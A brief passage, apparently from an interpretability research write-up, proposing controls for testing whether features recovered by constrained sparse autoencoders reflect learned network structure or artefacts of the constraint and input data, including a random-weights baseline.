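For real networks, researchers could change what the constraint relies on, by calculating new cluster centres from different images or training ordered SAEs with both new text and a new seed. They could also repeat Gerasimov and colleagues' control by training the constrained SAEs on a network with random weights. If the features recur just as often in that network, the agreement probably comes from the constraint or the input data rather than from anything the network has learned.
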